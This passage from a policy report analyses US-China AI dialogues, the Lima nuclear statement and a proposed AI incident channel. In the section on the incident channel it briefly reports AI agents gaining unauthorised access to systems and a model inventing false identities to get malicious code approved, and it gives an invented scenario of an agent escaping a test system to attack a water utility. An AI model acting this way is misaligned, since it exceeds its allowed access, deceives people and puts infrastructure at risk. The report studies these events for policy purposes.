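The officials give a different account. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risks, and that a text with Washington would reveal a gap between Beijing and Moscow because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. In the same essay, he calls Track 2 talks valuable but does not connect them with the statement. Vaddi and McGuire do not credit them either when they explain where the policy came from. Vaddi mentions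 only that think tanks and academics had begun to debate AI by 2022.

The wording of the Lima statement is a better clue than any of these accounts. In its 2022 policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Seoul text was similarly broad. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, as did the understanding that Hass and Kahl had reported in April.

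If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and warned the president directly, without an analyst checking the warning, the president would still make the decision. That would satisfy the Lima statement but not the American policy.

China rejected a broad version in September and accepted a narrow one in November, and the experts had already published a narrow one. The dialogue may have shown both governments which wording Beijing would accept. But negotiators usually shorten a sentence when the other side resists it, so they might have reached the narrow version without the dialogue.

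It is fairly clear that the dialogue did not create the American position. Kahl was running policy at the Pentagon when it published the 2022 review, so the position was already official when he later joined the dialogue. If the talks made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where Chinese members could tell officials that the principle was harmless and that the Americans meant it. That is plausible, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it. For now, the dialogue can be credited with finding the common ground early, and perhaps with helping the Chinese government accept it.

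Analysts also disagree about how much the statement achieved. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are very unlikely to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer. Sullivan replies that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each country would have kept humans in control anyway, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

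Sullivan hoped the statement would lead to more. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he calls it "a breaking of the seal" and says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that they did not seem interested. But a year later in Dubai, the experts used the Lima statement as the starting point for a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

### Did the work on risk tiers reach the official talks?

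The Dubai meeting is a second test, because the governments agreed to talk about AI only six months later, but there is no public sign that the risk tiers reached them. According to Quartz (2026), in July 2026 the two sides had still not decided what to discuss. No public statement by either government before September appears to mention risk tiers.

Some of Dubai's other subjects did come up. The exercise on non-state actors matches Scott Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists. But that idea was common in unofficial circles long before Dubai. After the November 2023 summit, *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, an article by Tsinghua researchers available in translation from CSIS, listed crime and terrorism among the most promising topics for official talks. In April 2025 Tsinghua's centre and the Carnegie Endowment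 discussed global monitoring of misuse by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *2025 China-U.S. Track II Dialogue* (2025). Bessent was also worried for a more immediate reason, the threat Mythos posed to American banks.

The clearest link between the unofficial talks and the official agenda is in articles by participants. Xiao has taken part in the Brookings dialogue since 2019, and her August 2026 advice on criminal misuse and AI system failures is close in subject to the two exercises her centre had helped run in Dubai. Singer, who convenes Track 2 talks on AI and spoke at the Carnegie meeting in 2025, wanted the official talks to start with testing for extreme risks, much as the National Committee's participants had recommended in October 2025.

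Officials preparing for the talks could easily have read both articles, but whether they used them is unknown. The two governments could also have settled on misuse and testing on their own. A scheme of numbered tiers in an official text would have been much stronger evidence of influence, because negotiators would be less likely to come up with the same scheme by chance.

### The sceptics and their critics

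A common complaint about unofficial talks is that the participants already believe in cooperation, and Kimmel has the best evidence for it. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

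Kimmel's sample is tiny, with 13 people found through his own contacts and referrals. The result is still believable, because an expert who thought the talks pointless would eventually stop traveling to Munich for them. Participants can value the talks without being soft on the other side. The Americans in the Brookings and Thailand talks include people who spent their careers planning for conflict with China, and the conversations can be rough. In one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of accidents, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The participant who told DefenseScoop this story thought he might have been joking.

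Before the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times, and Tech Policy Press credits them with helping to lay the groundwork. An anonymous member of the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that without Track 2, AI would probably not have been among the results of the 2023 summit. If these accounts are right, the experts helped bring the governments together but did not prepare them for the Geneva talks. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. The experts had spent years learning how differently the two countries saw AI, but either they failed to convey this or the delegations did not use it.

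Other critics point out that the participants have no authority. R. David Edelman, a former US official who took part in the Brookings dialogue, agrees but sees an advantage in this. He says governments can disown ideas that fail and adopt ones that work, and that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study. His view is compatible with Sullivan's that such talks are useful but cannot replace official ones.

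Lack of authority is a bigger handicap when the experts need information that only a government has. Schneider said in 2025 that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. She added that Washington had published policies on using AI in war, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from Beijing. A Chinese scholar can explain what a term means in Chinese debates but may not know, or be free to say, how the army plans to use AI.

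One way around the problem is to propose steps that each government can take alone. Since 2024, American and Chinese experts have discussed nuclear fail-safe reviews, in which a country checks its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons for weaknesses, including any that AI might create. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), such a review needs no treaty or verification, and neither country has to share the results. The experts want to move their talks up to Track 1.5 and get the governments to issue joint or coordinated statements.

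The same document also shows why sceptics suspect that talk replaces action. Its evidence of "remarkable progress" is a commitment to write a work plan and an invitation to a conference. Even some participants take the complaint seriously. The Tsinghua CISS podcast of May 2026 has a segment called "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" In October 2020 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed that their countries should work together on a crisis mechanism for AI. Almost six years later, in September 2026, the American plan for an AI incident alert system was still a proposal. Hass answers that progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. That may be true, but a dialogue that never advanced could be defended in the same way.

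A better defence is that only governments can set up a crisis line, so the delay was mainly their fault. The talks also cost little, and they are unlikely to have held up official action in 2025, when the two governments had no formal talks on AI for them to replace. The risk of delay is greater now that official talks exist. A government that wanted to stall could refer a difficult question to a panel of experts, and Kimmel reports that American hawks believe Beijing uses long negotiations to keep things as they are.

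Espionage is another worry. The former official in the Thailand group assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. He was relaxed about it because he wanted his views to reach Beijing and thought an intelligence report would get them there faster.

Most claims that these talks succeeded come from participants, hosts and funders. Secrecy makes this hard to avoid, since few others know what was said. But the organisers could publish dated proposals, as the National Committee does, so that others can judge which ones governments adopted.

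### How the August 2026 dialogue compares

The Asia Society's dialogue with the International Department was always meant to be a general forum. Its January 2024 meeting in New York covered subjects from geopolitics to cultural exchange, according to Asia Society, and the August 2026 agenda was almost as broad.

| | Experts on AI | Continuity | Published work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Specialists in AI, military affairs and war games | 13 rounds from October 2019 to November 2025, with fairly stable teams | A glossary, a joint paper and short notices |
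| CPIFA with Mundie and Summers | AI scientists, company executives and former senior officials | Three meetings by February 2025; the same American co-chairs at the second and third | Short notices without recommendations |
| National Committee and Green Fund | Scholars and people from the chip, telecoms and AI fields | Eight rounds by October 2025; AI on the agenda since at least 2023 | Agreed texts with detailed recommendations |
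| Asia Society and International Department | Nobody publicly identified as an AI specialist | Three numbered rounds from October 2023 to August 2026; a new Chinese host since 2025 | A Chinese summary that lists AI as a field for cooperation |

The August dialogue's advantage over the specialist dialogues was its access to Chinese officials. Serving officials took part, and the day before, the American delegation met Wang Huning, one of the most powerful people in the Chinese Communist Party. Published accounts of the specialist dialogues report no meeting at that level. If a Politburo member likes an idea about AI, a ministry will probably have to consider it.

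But the visitors needed a specific idea to present, and the specialists had already written several. Gu Minde reportedly called for joint guardrails and a defence against misuse. The National Committee's participants had agreed on more detailed recommendations in the same city ten months earlier, naming a target that neither country should attack, a kind of test to develop and the people who should discuss loss of control. No account of the August meetings mentions these recommendations.

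## What have the two governments agreed on AI since?

The official AI dialogue began on Sunday 20 September 2026, less than four weeks after the Beijing meeting, during a day of trade talks in New York. Later that week, the two governments agreed to meet again on AI and to open a line for telling each other about AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. The public texts on all of this amount to a few sentences.

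### New York, 20 September

Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American team. Xinhua's four-sentence account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade. It ends, "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, but this time the trade negotiators handled AI. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first" dialogue on the subject, according to a CCTV headline. Since the two governments had already met in Geneva, "first" can only mean the first of a new series. The negotiators had the advantage of knowing each other from several rounds of trade talks. But the arrangement also puts people who bargain over tariffs and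 technology in charge of safety, which makes it tempting to trade concessions in one area for concessions in the other. Washington did, however, keep chip controls out of the discussion in New York.

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents at the meeting. By Monday, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc. Trump also still had to approve the idea, according to sources cited in Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*. The Dominican Republic Post's explainer, *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), calls the system a "notification mechanism" through which each country would warn the other of a serious incident. Both articles appeared three days before the presidents met.

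The two teams probably did not get far into the details. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?").

### What the two governments published after the state visit

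Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, when public alarm about AI was unusually high. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and other AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tesla then called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering that would help America.

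Both presidents spoke more mildly about AI when they met at the White House on 24 September. According to Sputnik, Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reason to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths rather than guard against the other. He wanted them to work together to keep AI under human control and prevent its misuse. Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

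The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published a list of outcomes on Saturday. The passages on AI are nearly identical:

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
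| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump introduced "super intelligence" as his name for AI after complaining on social media that he disliked the usual one. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Even if Xi did agree, Chinese officials and media kept using "AI", including the State Council, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and a commentary of 1 October from the state-run site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promote the healthy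 and orderly development of AI worldwide"). A Hong Kong broadcaster put the Chinese for "super intelligence" in quotation marks when it reported on a speech by Bessent in November.

The difference in names could cause trouble later. Most people who work on AI use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. If a future agreement required warnings about "SI incidents", a lawyer could argue that it did not cover a fairly ordinary program that had shut down a hospital's computers. Both governments presumably mean the same thing for now, because the two lists otherwise match almost word for word.

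The dates differ slightly, since "in November" allows only a November meeting, while "by November" suggests it could come earlier. Sputnik's Chinese version of the White House text puts the next exchange "before November". The differences probably reflect loose drafting, since an American official who wanted an October meeting would have had little reason to hide it.

The stated purpose is closer to Beijing's broad description of the talks in May than to Bessent's. The September texts mention benefits as well as risks, but not criminals, terrorists or any other particular danger. Xi also used the phrase "risks and benefits" at the White House. American negotiators may not have minded, because a broad purpose still lets them raise the subjects they care about.

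The governments also did not promise a permanent series. Each list schedules only one further exchange, although China Economic Net calls the dialogue a new regular platform.

AI was a small part of the visit's results. According to Caixin, it was one of eight points on the Chinese list, which begins with the description of the relationship and support for each other's summits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details and the summit as lacking major breakthroughs. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and extended their trade truce by two months. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship less dependent on the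 two presidents.

### How would an incident channel work?

Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is "not clear what kind of incidents" would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel would be harder to use than the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some people have compared it. The leaders on that hotline commanded the weapons they needed to talk about, but an AI incident will probably start inside a company, and the president may be one of the last people to hear of it.

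A warning would therefore have to pass through several people. An engineer notices a problem and tells a manager, who decides whether to tell the government. An official there checks the report and calls the other country, where someone must pass the warning to whoever can act on it, such as a power company or a bank. The September agreement covers only the call between the two governments.

Yuyuan Tantian is more specific than either government about what the rest would require:

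| Question | What the governments have made public | What Yuyuan Tantian suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent has said "serious" ones | First define "major risk" and "serious loss of control" |
| Who has to report it? | Not public | No suggestion |
| How fast? | Not public | Set a time limit |
| To whom? | A "bilateral" channel, which Bessent calls "direct" | No suggestion |
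| What must the message include? | Not public | Decide which information to share |
| What if a country stays silent? | Not public | Some form of constraint |

Three cases from the summer of 2026 show why the definition of an incident matters. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In July, hundreds of agents broke into the systems of the American company Hugging Face. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented false identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Washington might have had to report all three to Beijing if an incident means any serious loss of control, but none of them if it means an AI system from one country causing harm in the other, because none is known to have harmed anyone in China.

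Nuclear safety is a precedent for the narrower rule. Both countries belong to a 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, that requires a state to give notice of a nuclear accident when radioactive material may cross a border and endanger another country. The test works because physicists can measure radiation and predict roughly where the wind will carry it. Nobody can predict an escaped AI agent's path in the same way, and it can reach any country with an internet connection within seconds. A border test for AI would have to rely on judgement about what the system could do.

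The US government does not run the leading American laboratories, so it can promise to report only the AI failures that companies tell it about. Beijing has more power over Chinese companies, but their employees may hesitate to report a failure upwards if they expect punishment. Companies in both countries will also worry about their reputations and their customers.

During the first hour of an incident, engineers may know only that an agent has stopped responding to commands. A government that waits until they understand why will send a better report, but possibly after the damage is done. One solution is to send a short alert at once and a fuller report some days later. The alert need only list the internet addresses the other side should block or the product it should disconnect.

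That solution would also help with secrecy. A complete report on an escaped agent would explain which software flaws the agent had used, and the other country's intelligence services could use the same flaws. Neither government will want to share that information. Either government could explain how to protect against the agent without revealing how it attacked, at least until software companies had fixed the flaws.

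A line is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the US shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese leaders may think taking such a call during a dispute rewards bad behaviour, or an official may fear speaking without instructions. Technical staff who talked every month would find it easier to answer. This appears to be the point of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

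Yuyuan Tantian wants constraints on a country that fails to report but does not propose any. No court could enforce them. If one government fails to report and the other finds out, the realistic penalty is that the other will stop sending its own warnings, which would leave both worse off.

### An invented example

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software. At six on a Friday evening, the agent escapes the test system and uses the company's account to rent servers abroad. By midnight, the staff have shut down every server they can find, but they cannot be sure no copies remain. At nine on Saturday morning, Beijing time, a surviving copy enters the control system of a water company in Ohio. The operators notice and switch to manual control. American investigators trace the intrusion to a Chinese company's account.

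If "incident" means harm in the other country, nobody in Hangzhou has to report anything until Saturday, and Beijing may learn about the intrusion from an angry American official. If it means loss of control, the duty to report starts at six on Friday, and a prompt warning would give American companies up to 15 hours to block the agent.

Washington is also much more likely to believe the warning if it arrives on Friday evening, before any American has noticed anything, because a government planning an attack would have no reason to announce it. After the intrusion, "our agent escaped" is also what a government would say if it had ordered the attack.

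Laboratories run enormous numbers of tests, and if the broader definition meant that each brief loss of control produced an international alert, the people receiving the alerts would soon stop reading them carefully. Both governments would need a scale of severity. An agent that escapes for a minute inside a closed test system might go into an annual summary, while one that reaches the open internet and can attack infrastructure would require an immediate call. Yuyuan Tantian puts common standards for classifying and grading risks at the top of its list, arguing that later coordination is impossible without a shared definition of major risk.

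If a criminal gang instead downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack the same water company, a channel for loss of control would not cover the attack. The model would be doing what its users asked, so nobody would have lost control of it, and the company that published it would know nothing about the gang. In May, Bessent emphasised the danger of misuse by criminals, whereas the examples Yuyuan Tantian gives are models that escape or get out of control. The two governments could therefore both support "a channel for AI incidents" while expecting to use it for different things.

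### From October to Shenzhen

On 3 October, a week after the state visit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported, from an interview with Bessent, that Washington was still planning to propose the system. Later that month, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the two sides were discussing whether cooperation on AI could be one of the results of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November.

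Bessent gave his fullest account of the American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, whose purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that he confirmed they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), by the Hong Kong broadcaster ifeng, reports that he hoped to build the channel jointly with China, which suggests it was not yet operating.

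His plans overlap with Yuyuan Tantian's suggestions on the incident channel. The two also complement each other on testing, because two countries cannot grade a model's risk without some agreement on how to measure what it can do. If both countries tested whether a model can break into a bank, but the American test gave it an hour and the Chinese one gave it a week, the same model could look harmless in the United States and dangerous in China.

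They differ on Yuyuan Tantian's third topic. The heading is a call for a wider framework of US-China exchanges, but under it Yuyuan Tantian argues that China should participate fully in discussions of AI and that more countries should be heard, because deepfakes and threats to public safety affect everyone. This recalls Beijing's demand in Geneva that the United Nations take a leading role, and Bessent's reported plans contain nothing like it. Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and California could try it first. A state could arrange exchanges between researchers, but it could not make commitments for American intelligence agencies or the armed forces.

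Yuyuan Tantian presents the three topics as realistic directions and does not attribute them to the Chinese government. They are not an official agenda, but they are a fair guide to Chinese thinking because the account is connected to the state broadcaster and spoke with someone on the negotiating side.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Their published opening remarks were warm and general. Xi spoke of managing differences and building on progress, and Trump asked for more purchases from American farmers (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI and export controls.

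The news on AI came a day later, from Bessent. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
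- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved

These are different commitments. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor would be too slow. Under the first version, a human would have to take part in each decision to fire. Under the second and third, the gun could keep working as it does now, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack might also satisfy the third version, because a human started the operation.

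"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer switched the system on that morning. The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 was narrower but clearer, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and required humans to control it. If the new understanding extends to conventional forces, it is a bigger step than that statement. But the AsiaOne report contains only Bessent's account, with no Chinese confirmation and no agreed wording, and neither government can hold the other to much until both publish the same text.

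When Trump agreed to the alert line in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. An alert line fits that position because it does not restrict what American companies may build. A shared testing standard fits less clearly. If both governments agreed that a model above a certain score was dangerous, someone would soon ask why companies could still release it. This may be why Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices", which each country can adopt or ignore.

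It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In its summary of Bessent's speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) refers to "a new Shenzhen dialogue", so Washington may have counted the presidents' meeting, or talks alongside it, as the promised exchange. In his remarks after the trip, as reported by AsiaOne, Bessent did not mention a separate session on AI, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the channel. The record on trade is better, since China's commerce ministry gave 13 November as the date of the new Board of Trade's first meeting, which took place by video.

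Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, as the remaining business for that meeting, and does not mention AI.

### Disputes alongside the talks

The argument over distillation was still going on when the official talks began. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over it earlier in September. The same ministry announced the first AI dialogue, so the officials defending Chinese AI companies against American accusations also had a part in the safety talks.

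The two governments clashed more sharply over chips in November. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier rules stopped Chinese laboratories from importing the best Nvidia chips, but the laboratories could still rent time on the same chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne.

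Bessent defended the restrictions. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

This came close to testing the disagreement between Singer, who wants to keep chips apart from safety talks, and Xiao Qian, who advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting. Washington ignored Xiao's advice, and the meeting went ahead. Bessent said it even produced an agreement on military AI that competition would not affect. That favours Singer only slightly, because Xi was hosting the APEC summit and had a trade truce to protect, so he had strong reasons to receive Trump whatever the Commerce Department did.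 Working-level talks on testing are easier to cancel or to fill with empty statements, and there is no clear record that any took place in November.

### Is there a link to the August dialogue?

The AI passages in the two governments' lists do not mention the Beijing dialogue of 25 August, and no official appears to have linked it to what followed. Xinhua attributes the agreements to the presidents' talks during the state visit. Its report from New York refers to the consensus between the heads of state and to earlier official talks.

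Much of the work had also started before the Asia Society's delegation arrived in Beijing. By July, a first official meeting on AI was already planned for September under Bessent, and it took place as planned. The August dialogue therefore cannot have caused the meeting, although it could have influenced the agenda, which was still open.

The incident channel is a less settled case, because Bessent's proposal became public only around 20 September and Trump had yet to approve it the next day. A suggestion made in August could in principle have reached Washington in time. But the closest idea in the published remarks from Beijing was Gu Minde's "defence mechanism" against misuse, which Xinhua did not describe as a system of alerts. The idea of a crisis mechanism also predated the dialogue. Brookings and Tsinghua experts had agreed on the need for one in October 2020, and Xi called for early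 warning and emergency response in July 2026. After the summer's incidents with escaped agents, officials probably did not need a think tank to suggest such a channel.

The other results resemble the work of different groups. The understanding on military decisions extends the principle of the 2024 nuclear statement, and there are no reports that anyone raised military AI at the August meeting. Bessent announced the exchange of testing methods in a speech to the National Committee, whose Track 2 participants had recommended something similar in October 2025. Yuyuan Tantian's call for graded risks resembles the tiers that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed in Dubai. It spoke to "core participants" in Track 2 dialogues before writing its article, but did not name them or say which dialogue they belonged to.

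None of these resemblances proves influence, since testing and risk levels are standard subjects in AI safety discussions. But if unofficial talks did shape the official agenda, these specialist groups are more likely to have done so than the August dialogue. Further evidence could still emerge if a participant publishes a memoir or the Asia Society releases any notes it may have passed to officials in Washington.
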